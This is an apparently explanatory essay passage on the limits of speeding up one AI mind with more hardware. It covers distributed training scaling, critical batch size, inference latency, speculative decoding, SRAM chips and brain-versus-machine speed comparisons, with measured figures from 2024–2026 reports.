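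The length of the chain depends on the method as well as the problem. In school arithmetic, people add two long numbers from right to left, because each column may need a carry from the column before. A computer chip can instead work out for blocks of digits at once whether they would pass a carry along, and then combine the answers in a few rounds. A program may therefore have a long chain only because nobody has looked for a shorter one. An AI that could rewrite its own software might find some of these shorter chains.

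Other problems seem to require steps that must be done one after another. In a "time-lock puzzle", the task is to find the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large fixed number each time. Anyone who knows the prime factors of the fixed number can take a shortcut, but everyone else is meant to do the squarings in order, which a thousand computers could do hardly any faster than one.

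Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, has a more general version of this idea. Theorists count a problem as highly parallel if the solving time grows very slowly with the problem's size (as a power of the logarithm) when the number of processors can grow as a power of the size. An ordinary computer can solve "P-complete" problems, such as working out the output of a logic circuit from its inputs, in reasonable time. A highly parallel method for any one of them would give a highly parallel method for every problem that ordinary computers can solve in reasonable time. Theorists have long suspected that no such method exists.

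If they are right, some thinking probably resists extreme parallelism, but this doesn't exclude a speed-up of 200. Imagine a circuit with a million logic gates in 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates each. The layers have to wait for each other, but 200 processors can get through each layer in five rounds and finish 200 times sooner than one processor. What limits the speed-up is the ratio of total work to longest chain, and nobody can calculate that ratio for the thoughts of a human-level AI before someone has designed one. (For language models, which write one token after another, it is possible to be more specific.)

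### Training one model on thousands of processors

The best measurements of very large AI jobs come from training, because companies spread a single training run over thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). In each step of training, the computer calculates a correction to the model's parameters for each example in a batch, averages the corrections and applies the result. Different GPUs can work on different examples at the same time, but the steps must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. Extra GPUs can shorten training by finishing each step sooner, or by processing a larger batch so that training needs fewer steps.

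In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University measured how quickly GPUs complete training steps. They used models of the Llama 2 design with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and clusters of up to 2,048 Nvidia H100s. For each setup, they ran 60 steps, discarded the first ten and averaged the rest.

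In one series of tests, every GPU handled two examples per step, so the batch grew with the cluster. This is weak scaling, the easier case. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each GPU's throughput fell by 37 percent as the cluster grew from 128 GPUs to 2,048, so sixteen times the hardware did about ten times the work. The GPUs spent much of their time waiting but drew almost as much power as before, 620 watts each instead of 658.

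The cause was communication between GPUs. The team used a common method in which each GPU stores only a slice of the model. Before computing a layer, the GPUs have to collect its slices from each other, and afterwards they have to combine their corrections and redistribute them. The software passes this data around a ring, so an exchange takes longer with every added machine, while the computing each GPU does per step stays the same. On small clusters, a GPU can fetch the next layer while it computes the current one, which hides the delay. Beyond 128 GPUs, the exchanges took longer than the computing that was supposed to hide them.

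In another series, Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 examples and increased the cluster from 16 GPUs to 256. This approach, called strong scaling, is closer to what an owner would attempt by running one mind faster. Once there were more GPUs than examples, the team had to split the model's own calculations between GPUs, which left each GPU very little to compute between exchanges. The GPUs reached 40 percent of their rated speed on the smallest cluster and less than 15 percent on the largest, so sixteen times the hardware made the job less than six times faster. In a similar test on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, the share of rated speed fell by more than 30 percent for both the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models.

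Faster chips had the same problem. An H100 is rated to do arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but the links between neighbouring GPUs are only 1.5 times as fast. Training achieved 60 percent of the rated speed on A100s but 41 percent on H100s, so it ran about 2.2 times as fast on the newer chips.

The 37 percent loss, however, is specific to one method. When the team split each layer's arithmetic among small groups of GPUs on the 2,048-GPU cluster, fewer GPUs took part in each of the large exchanges, and throughput rose by 53 percent. If that gain was measured against the run that had lost 37 percent, the change recovered nearly all of the loss.

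### Later measurements

Engineers have since achieved better results on larger clusters. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, gives a speed-up of 13.96 for a 7-billion-parameter model on sixteen times as many GPUs. The team behind Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, went from 32 GPUs to 4,096 and kept about 80 percent of the ideal speed-up, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Their software had been making many small exchanges, each with a fixed delay regardless of size, and the delays added up even though the network had spare capacity. To reach 80 percent, the team changed the model, the communication software and the network settings.

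*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports the largest of these tests, which trained a model called Internal-2T on up to 12,288 GPUs. When the batch size grew with the cluster, each GPU was 98.2 percent as productive on 12,288 GPUs as on 4,096. When the cluster doubled from 6,144 GPUs and the batch size stayed the same, each GPU was only 91.7 percent as productive as before.

Results are much worse where the network is slow or the job is small. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports near-ideal scaling only where the GPUs communicated very little or had ample connections between them. With the simplest method, in which every GPU holds a complete copy of the model, efficiency fell by 10 to 30 percent each time the cluster doubled in size. *SCAPE* (2026) describes a way to train while exchanging only a small part of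 the corrections. On sixteen times the hardware, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained less than three times faster with an ordinary method and almost nine times faster with the new method and some memory-saving changes.

The tests with a fixed batch are the most relevant to a single mind. The last column of the table shows what share of the time on the smaller cluster would have to be serial for Amdahl's law to give the same speed-up.

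| Job of fixed size | GPUs | Speed-up | Ideal | Equivalent serial part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters (Fernandez and colleagues) | 16 to 256 | under 6 | 16 | over 11% |
| 1.8 billion, ordinary method (*SCAPE*) | 4 to 64 | 2.8 | 16 | 31% |
| 1.8 billion, reduced exchange (*SCAPE*) | 4 to 64 | 8.8 | 16 | 5% |
| Apertus, 70 billion (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*) | 32 to 4,096 | about 102 | 128 | 0.2% |
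| Internal-2T (*Generalized Tensor Parallelism*) | 6,144 to 12,288 | 1.83 | 2 | 9% |

Apertus shows that a hundredfold speed-up of a fixed job is possible. But it started from only 32 GPUs, and a company that already uses thousands has less to gain. If 9 percent of each Internal-2T step on 6,144 GPUs is serial, no number of additional GPUs could process that batch more than eleven times faster. Better networks and software could raise that limit by reducing the 9 percent, but communication overhead often grows with the cluster, which would lower the limit.

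The usual remedy for communication delays, computing while data is in transit, also has limits. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that the two activities can slow each other on a GPU by more than the overlap saves. Their models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. In their early tests, adding subnetworks reduced throughput even though the useful arithmetic per token hardly changed, because the GPUs still had to store and update every parameter.

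### The critical batch size

The clusters with the best results used large batches, which gave each GPU plenty of computation to do between exchanges. A training team can follow Gustafson and enlarge the batch whenever it enlarges the cluster. This keeps the GPUs busy, but it shortens training only if larger batches reduce the number of steps.

Up to a point, adding processors speeds up training proportionally, because they can process a larger batch of examples in the same time. Each example gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more examples removes some of the noise. A better estimate allows a larger change per step, so doubling a small batch roughly halves the number of steps. Once the average is accurate, more examples improve it little. The size of each change is still limited, because the best direction is different after the parameters have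 moved.

In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off with a formula for the number of steps, S, and the number of training tokens, D, that a model needs to reach a given level of error:

(S/Smin − 1) × (D/Dmin − 1) = 1

Smin is the fewest steps that could be enough, with enormous batches, and Dmin is the least data that could be enough, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is Bcrit = Dmin/Smin. Since the batch size B is D/S, the formula can be rearranged:

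D = Dmin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

S = Smin + Dmin/B

The second line has the same form as Amdahl's law. Smin is the serial part, Dmin is the divisible work, and the batch size takes the place of the number of processors. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. With a batch ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and eleven times the minimum data. Even with perfect communication between processors, using ten times the hardware to process those larger batches would make training only 1.8 times as fast and require 5.5 times as much computation. Measurements of GPU efficiency don't show this loss, because every GPU is busy the whole time.

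### How the critical batch size grows

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras found in *Power Lines* (2025) that the formula fitted their training runs well except at very small batch sizes. OpenAI researchers had linked the critical batch size to the model's level of error, but in the Cerebras runs it instead grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training data and did not depend on the size of the model.

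Because the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data allows batches ten times larger, which can occupy ten times as many GPUs. But since Smin is Dmin/Bcrit, the minimum number of steps also grows tenfold. Bergsma and colleagues quote a similar formula, from a 2024 study by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, for the batch size at which training needs 20 percent more data than the minimum. Applied to the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, it gives 36 million tokens per batch and about 420,000 steps in a row. This is a long extrapolation from a model with 302 million parameters, so the real figure could be quite different.

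Larger data sets allow larger batches, so a small model with a lot of data can be quicker to train than a large model with less. In one comparison by Bergsma and colleagues, which used large batches for both sizes of model, models with 266 million parameters and 80 training tokens per parameter took less time and computation to train than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

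The critical size also changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured it directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that didn't noticeably increase the error. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. An older shortcut, which estimates the critical size from the noise in the corrections, produced values too low by several orders of magnitude.

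Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, starting with a batch of 1,024 documents and doubling it twice during training. This run needed 43 percent fewer steps than one that stayed at 1,024, and its final error was slightly lower. A run that used batches of 4,096 documents from the beginning saved 75 percent of the steps, but its final error was 0.002 higher than that of the small-batch run (2.551 against 2.549), which a team might accept in order to finish sooner.

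### Revisions to the formula in 2026

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that smaller batches do not always need less data, contrary to what the 2018 formula implies. Under a schedule that many developers now use, which keeps the size of the parameter changes constant for most of training, small batches need less data to reach a modest level of performance, but larger batches overtake them as training continues. The paper replaces the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches the target performance, and an optimal one, which reaches it with the least data. Both increase as the target rises.

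In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) also starts from the fact that the best batch size in practice isn't one, as the old formula implies. His alternative predicts a model's error, L, from its number of parameters N, the batch size M in tokens and the number of steps K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

The other letters are constants fitted to training runs. The best batch size for a given amount of data grows roughly as the 0.57 power of that amount. As in the earlier studies, the number of steps needed to reach a target hardly depends on model size. Schaipp cautions that the formula predicts the error poorly for very large or very small amounts of data. Under the formula, even an infinitely large batch would remove only the term with M and leave the term with K, so the model would still need a minimum number of steps.

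That minimum depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns the averaged corrections into parameter changes. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones, Muon and SOAP. AdamW performed worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP remained stable and effective with up to 100 million tokens per batch. In one experiment, the team used Muon to train a 30-billion-parameter model on batches of 25 million tokens and again on batches of 75 million. Training with the larger batches took about a third as many steps. The two versions scored similarly on most tests, but the large-batch version did worse on a harder test of general knowledge (55.6 against 58.2).

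*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* also used Muon. With one sequence of about 8,000 tokens on each of 12,288 GPUs, its batch was about 100 million tokens, the largest size that Khona and colleagues tested. Tripling the cluster again at one sequence per GPU would raise the batch to about 300 million tokens. The GPUs might remain 98 percent productive, but the number of training steps might hardly fall.

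There is no general recipe for training with larger batches. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) compared five optimizers, tuning each one separately for every batch size. SOAP was best with batches of up to a million tokens, but an older method, Shampoo, overtook it at two million. They also tried hundreds of rules for adjusting Muon's settings to larger batches, and the best rule for language models differed from the best rule for image recognition. So a developer who suddenly gains far more hardware may have to redo much of this tuning, which takes time and computation.

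Another experiment in the same paper suggests that part of the serial work in training may be avoidable. Dang and colleagues increased a model's batch size sixteenfold partway through training, which raised its error compared with a small-batch run. They then kept making small-batch updates in only 768 of the roughly 85 million directions in which the parameters could move, choosing those where the error curved most sharply. This removed 35 to 59.5 percent of the added error over the next 8 percent of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3 percent. Most of the model could apparently learn in large steps, and a better optimizer might need many small ones in only a few directions.

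## How fast one language model can be made to think

The second premise is that running one copy of a trained AI on more processors will produce the same thoughts sooner. Companies that sell access to language models routinely try this, because some customers pay extra for speed. Current models do much of their reasoning in writing, often producing thousands of tokens of working notes before they answer, so the number of tokens one copy can write per second is a reasonable measure of how fast it thinks.

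### From one token to the next

A language model consists of layers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80. The computer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the newest token's list through the layers in order. In each layer, a step called attention combines the list with a stored record of the earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms the result. Both steps multiply the list by large tables of parameters. The output of the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

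A language model calculates each layer from the output of the layer before it, and it can't start a new token until it has the previous one. In a model with 100 layers, a line of reasoning 10,000 tokens long therefore takes a million layer calculations, one after another. Reading is faster because the computer has the user's whole text from the start and can pass all of its tokens through each layer together. This helps to explain why input is cheaper than output. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra*, for a model released in September 2026, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

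The work within each layer can be divided among many processors. A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per token. Suppose each layer has four multiplications that must follow one another, and each involves adding up about 10,000 products. Adding in pairs takes 14 rounds, so the longest chain of operations through 100 layers is only about 6,000. Dividing the total work by the longest chain gives a possible speed-up of about 30 million over a single arithmetic unit. The time it takes to move numbers around limits the speed of one copy much more tightly than the order of the calculations does.

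Most of that movement is between memory and processor. For each new token, a chip has to fetch every parameter the model uses. In the common 16-bit format each parameter is two bytes, so Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). According to Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), Nvidia's H100 can read 3.3 terabytes (TB) a second from memory and perform 10^15 operations a second. At those rates, reading the parameters takes 42 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.14 milliseconds. (An H100 holds only 80 GB, so the model would need at least two of them, but the ratio between the two times would be the same.) If the chips generated text for only one user at a time, their arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

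Petaflop/s, which Alexander used to compare computers, are therefore a poor guide to how well a computer runs a language model. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and chip sales to estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips had improved more at running models than in rated arithmetic speed. However, capacity measures total throughput, and the speed of a single copy can grow much more slowly.

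### Adding more of the same chip

For example, suppose that a model has 100 GB of active parameters and that each chip reads 8 TB a second. One chip needs 12.5 milliseconds to read the parameters, so it writes 80 tokens a second. Splitting every layer equally across eight chips cuts the reading time to about 1.6 milliseconds.

But each chip then has only part of each result, so the chips must synchronise, or combine their parts, before any of them can go on. If the model has 100 layers and the chips synchronise twice per layer, taking 5 microseconds each time, this adds 1 millisecond to the time per token.

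| Chips | Reading (ms) | Synchronising (ms) | Tokens per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 80 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1 | 390 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 1 | 840 | 10 |
| 512 | 0.02 | 1 | 980 | 12 |

This model cannot exceed 1,000 tokens a second, however many chips it runs on, because adding chips shortens the reading but not the synchronising, as in Amdahl's law. If the owner went from eight chips to 1,600, the 200-fold increase in Alexander's example, the model would speed up from 390 tokens a second to 990, or about two and a half times.

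The example is generous to large machines, because it holds the synchronising time constant. On real chips it tends to grow. Erdil approximates the time per token as

time = L × S × 2h × (√N − 1) + M / (N × R)

L is the number of layers, S the number of synchronisations per layer, h the time a message takes between neighbouring chips (about a microsecond), N the number of chips, M the size of the parameters and R the speed at which one chip reads memory. The square root appears because engineers split each table of parameters by both rows and columns, so each synchronisation involves only about √N chips. As N grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so beyond a certain number of chips, adding more slows the model down, even with an unlimited budget.

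For Llama 3 70B, with four synchronisations per layer, the formula gives about 150 tokens a second on 8 H100 chips, a maximum of 234 on 26 chips, and only about 160 on 100 chips. An owner with 100 chips would do better to run three copies of the model at the maximum speed, each on 26 chips. On very large machines, engineers would pass the messages through a branching network, which has shorter delays, so speed would fall more gradually than the formula implies.

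In the formula, speed at the best number of chips grows roughly with the cube root of memory speed, so doubling memory speed makes the model only about 26 percent faster. In Erdil's more detailed version, which includes the limited capacity of the links between chips, Llama 3 70B with parameters stored in 8 bits reaches at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100. Two generations of improvement in every part of the chip made a single copy less than one and a half times as fast.

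Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that maximum speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, for models that use all their parameters on every token. Measurements that Reiner Pope and colleagues published in 2022 fit this well. Google's PaLM models took at least 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. An owner who used extra hardware to run a larger, more able model would therefore get slower thinking, unless something else about the model changed.

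According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same work, each doubling of the cost per token would make the model four times faster, without limit, if there were no fixed delays. Quadrupling the speed this way takes eight times as many chips, so even in this ideal case, 200 times the hardware would make the model about 34 times faster. In practice, eight linked H100s using one common communication method need 30 microseconds to combine their results, even if the result is a single byte. Erdil assumes a faster method that takes at least 6.8 microseconds, which is still longer than the 5 in the example.

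### The price of speed

Companies rarely run a model as fast as they can, because a chip that serves one user at a time leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Instead, they group requests from many users into a batch, so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares this to putting several passengers on one bus. On an H100 running a 16-bit model, the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the parameters only when the batch contains about 300 requests.

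Extra passengers do slow the bus down, because the chips must also read each user's record of earlier text. Suppose that each record in the illustrative example takes up 1 GB. With 100 users on the eight chips, each step involves reading 200 GB instead of 101. Each user gets about 240 tokens a second instead of 390, but the chips write about 24,000 a second in total, 62 times as many as for one user. (This assumes that the arithmetic fits within the reading time and that synchronising takes no longer.)

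Much of the throughput that forecasters use to estimate numbers of copies depends on this kind of sharing. In its estimate for Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI assumed that users would accept 35 tokens a second. At that speed, the 400,000 tokens a second from one rack would serve about 11,000 users at once, or roughly 160 per chip.

Long texts make sharing less efficient. Mistral Large 2, a French model with 123 billion parameters, keeps a record of about 360 kilobytes for every token of text. At 100,000 tokens, the record is 36 GB, and the chips must read all of it to write one more token. With more than seven such users, their records take longer to read than the model's parameters. Erdil calculates that, at $2 an hour for an H100, reading the records alone would cost about $6 per million tokens written. A design that compresses the record, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's, reduces this about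 sixfold.

The last increases in speed are the most expensive. In Erdil's efficient setup for an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B, 136 users share seven H100s, and each user gets 107 tokens a second at $0.27 per million. The maximum is 189 tokens a second, for one user on 24 chips. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each comes to about $70 per million tokens, so the user would pay around 260 times as much per token for 1.8 times the speed. A few more people could share the 24 chips with little loss of speed, but the price would still be far above $0.27.

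The speeds that companies offer to everyone are on a cheaper part of this curve. OpenAI promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed in its *Fast mode* guide. According to CloudZero, which helps businesses control their computing costs, Fast mode doubles the price of GPT-6 Astra, while customers willing to wait can use the model for half the standard price. The software company Appwrite notes that Anthropic also charged double for a 2.5-fold speed-up of its Claude Opus 4.8. These prices depend partly on what customers will pay, so they are only a rough guide to the hardware involved.

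### Keeping the parameters on the chip

One way past the ceiling is to keep the model's parameters in SRAM, the very fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units. SRAM takes up a lot of space on the chip, so an ordinary GPU has only tens of megabytes of it. If the designer gives most of the chip to SRAM and the owner buys enough chips, the whole model fits and the parameters never have to move far.

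Groq, a company whose technology Nvidia acquired in a $20 billion deal in December 2025, built chips of this kind. Its earlier chips could read up to 80 TB a second from memory, 24 times as fast as an H100. But Erdil found that Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service running on Nvidia's GPUs, as one would expect if delays between chips matter more than memory speed.

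The newer Groq 3 LPX rack addresses both problems. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that it links 256 chips with about 500 megabytes of SRAM each, for 128 GB in total, and that a signal takes 350 nanoseconds to travel between chips. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, working with a text of 100,000 tokens. The next fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favours Groq, because its test system handled one request at a time while the public services shared their hardware among customers. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model.

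Together, the 256 chips can read 40,000 TB a second. At that rate, the rack could read Gemma's 31 GB of parameters in less than a microsecond, yet in the independent test each token took about 290 microseconds. This may be partly because the layers have to run in order. Erdil notes that Groq's earlier systems relied heavily on pipelining, in which different chips hold different layers and a token passes from one chip to the next. A chip's memory then isn't used for that token until the token reaches it. If only one chip read at a time, reading all the parameters would take about 200 microseconds, however many chips the rack had.

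Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Er (2026) writes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that each wafer has 44 GB of SRAM, and that Cerebras spreads a model's layers over several wafers in a pipeline. Most communication within a layer can therefore stay on one wafer. A model with a trillion parameters in 4-bit format would fill about a dozen wafers. The additional wafers would let the model fit and serve more users, but each token would still have to pass through them all in order.

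Both designs do use extra hardware to gain speed. Gemma 4 31B would fit on one modern GPU, but holding it in 8-bit format takes about 62 Groq chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A trillion-parameter model would need about 2,000, or eight racks. But an owner can't get this speed by adding more GPUs. In an overhang, most of the spare hardware would be what AI companies had already bought, and chips that keep the whole model in SRAM are a small part of that.

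### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding partly gets around the rule that each token must wait for the one before it. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens one by one. The large model then checks the whole draft in a single pass, just as it reads several tokens of a user's text together. The chips fetch the large model's parameters once for the whole draft, and the extra arithmetic uses units that would otherwise be idle.

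The checking rule preserves the quality of the text because the output has exactly the same probabilities as text written by the large model alone. If the small model gave its chosen token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement from the tokens that the small model rated less likely than the large model does.

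If each token has the same chance a of passing, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per round as

(1 − a^k) / (1 − a)

Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent for models in the Llama family. Suppose the acceptance rate, a, is 80 percent and the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one. A draft of seven tokens then yields about four tokens in the time of 1.7 passes through the large model, so writing is 2.3 times as fast. Drafting 20 tokens reduces the speed-up to 1.6, because most of the later tokens are discarded. Even if drafting took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − a), which is five in this case. The limit depends on how predictable the text is, and a small model presumably has the most trouble guessing the most original parts of a line of thought.

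In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 tokens a second to 71 and raises the cost per token by 12 percent. This is mainly a software change. An owner with spare processors could also check several alternative drafts at once, but the number of possible continuations multiplies with every token, so each additional processor would soon add little.

Drafting is serial in the basic method, since the small model writes one token at a time. In June 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi used a newer method called DFlash, in which the small model fills a block of blank positions in one pass. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports that this lets the large model confirm more tokens per check. The small model also uses only a limited stretch of the preceding text, so drafting doesn't get slower as the text gets longer.

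Some researchers go further and build the main model to write this way. Such models, often called diffusion language models, start with a block of blanks and fill in many at once over several passes. The choice of one token can't depend on the others chosen in the same pass. If a sentence could equally well mention New York or Los Angeles, a model that fills both blanks in one pass may write "New Angeles". More passes reduce these errors but also reduce the speed gain. An owner could not apply this approach to a finished human-level AI without retraining it.

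### Changing what the chips have to read

Storing each parameter in fewer bits speeds up a model by reducing the data the processors must read. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's efficient setups generate 83 tokens a second with 16-bit parameters, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit, and the cost per million tokens falls from $0.70 to $0.23. But using too few bits can make a model less capable. Xiaomi found that converting all of MiMo-V2.5-Pro to 4 bits made it worse at complex reasoning and programming, so it converted only the experts, which are subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens, and retrained the model to tolerate the change. Because the experts contain most of the parameters, this still removed most of the reading.

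Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the chips have less to read. Erdil puts the maximum speed for DeepSeek-V3 at 215 tokens a second on 14 H100s, compared with 122 tokens a second on 48 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters in total but uses all of them for every token. Batching reduces this advantage because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one in 32 experts, chosen at random, the chips read 3 percent of the experts for one user, 64 percent for 32 users and 96 percent for 100.

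Rearranging the steps within each layer can reduce synchronisation. In most models, the feedforward step starts only after attention has finished. Google's PaLM models ran the two steps in parallel and added the results, which can halve the number of synchronisations per layer. The benefit is large when one user is waiting for the next token, but small during training.

These changes can raise the speed much more than adding chips of the same kind. In the illustrative example, going from 64 chips to 512 raises the speed from 840 tokens a second to 980. With one synchronisation per layer instead of two, the 64 chips would write about 1,440 tokens a second, and speculative decoding with a 2.3-fold gain would raise that to about 3,300. The owner would need no new hardware, but would have to train the model from the start with one synchronisation per layer.

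### The fastest services in 2026

AI companies combined several of these methods in 2026.

| Model and month | Size | Hardware | Speed of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, February | undisclosed, but smaller than OpenAI's main model | Cerebras wafers | over 1,000 tokens a second |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed, June | 1 trillion parameters | 8 GPUs | about 1,000 tokens a second |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, August | undisclosed | Cerebras wafers | up to 750 tokens a second |
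| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX, August | 31 billion parameters | rack of 256 Groq chips | 3,431 tokens a second |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, October | undisclosed | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | up to 8 times Standard |

Until August, very fast service usually meant using a smaller model. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes one such model, designed by OpenAI for programmers who want immediate answers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, could run up to 14 times faster than its Standard service. If both figures refer to the same conditions, Standard produced about 54 tokens a second. Er's comparison implies about 68 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI offered Ultrafast only to selected customers at first and, according to Appwrite, did not publish a price.

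Xiaomi achieved its speed without special chips. It charged three times the usual price for about ten times the speed. This does not necessarily contradict the rule that speed is expensive, because the two prices are for different systems. Xiaomi and its partner, the TileRT system team, had changed the software and the format of the parameters as well as the service. The price was also promotional, for a two-week trial that Xiaomi restricted because it had little hardware to spare.

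The most recent of these services also runs on ordinary GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, attributes the eightfold speed to better software, which OpenAI developed with the help of its internal models. Harris doesn't say how much of the gain came from the software and how much from giving each customer a larger share of the chips. Still, if AI models can write software that makes them faster, an AI might speed itself up considerably before its owner added any processors. Such gains come from removing avoidable delays, so they should become harder to find as fewer remain.

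The results also show that Erdil's maximum speeds can be exceeded. On eight GPUs, MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote almost five times as fast as the maximum Erdil had estimated a year earlier for DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model, on 14 H100s. Some of the difference probably comes from newer chips. Erdil had also assumed that a small model would draft tokens one at a time, whereas Xiaomi used DFlash. Finally, Erdil assumed that nobody could reduce the fixed delay at each synchronisation, but TileRT's software for UltraSpeed may have done so.

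None of these cases is a 200-fold speed-up, and none resulted from simply adding more of the same processors. Tenfold gains over ordinary service are now on sale, however, and the Groq result suggests that much higher speeds are possible for models small enough to fit in its memory. (What these speeds amount to in human terms depends on how one compares tokens with thoughts.)

Faster writing doesn't shorten a whole task by the same factor. In Cerebras's own test on GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast as on Standard. If its writing was 14 times as fast throughout, about 12 percent of the original time must have gone to something the wafers did not speed up.

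A model can also finish sooner by writing less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models, released in November 2026, get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A model that needs half as many tokens to solve a problem solves it in about half the time on the same chips.

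## Comparing machines with brains: speed and size

Forecasts of very fast minds often start from the speed of individual components. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimates that a digital mind's components would run ten million times faster than neurons, and that its signals would travel about two million times faster than nerve signals. The first figure compares a processor running at two billion cycles a second with a neuron that can fire about 200 times a second. Both ratios are far larger than Alexander's factor of 200.

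*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a more cautious estimate. It supposes that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and that they must switch 1,000 times in a row to do the work of a single spike, the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times, so

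10^9 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

and a digital mind could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The estimate concerns what is physically possible, not what any particular computer would do.

The thousand switchings cover only passing on a spike. A neuron also has to combine its inputs, and according to the supplement, scientists don't agree on how many transistors this would take. The page argues that it would be surprising if the longest chain needed well over a thousand further switchings. With exactly a thousand more, the factor would fall to 5,000, so this uncertainty hardly weakens the conclusion.

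Communication is a bigger problem. A thousand switchings take one microsecond, but on LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). If a mind spread over that machine had to wait for one such message per spike, it would lose about half of its 10,000-fold advantage from that delay alone.

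### Few steps, billions of neurons

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people recognise a picture in about half a second, although a neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs. The brain therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. It does so much in so few steps because billions of neurons work at the same time.

A machine with enough parallel parts could get through a short chain of steps very fast. But a machine with fewer parts than a brain has to do one after another what the brain does all at once. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Suppose that each carries one spike a second, and that a processor core handles a billion spikes a second. The core would need 100,000 seconds, more than a day, to get through one second of brain activity,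 even though its clock is millions of times faster than a neuron. It would take 100,000 such cores to match the brain's speed, assuming they lost no time to communication.

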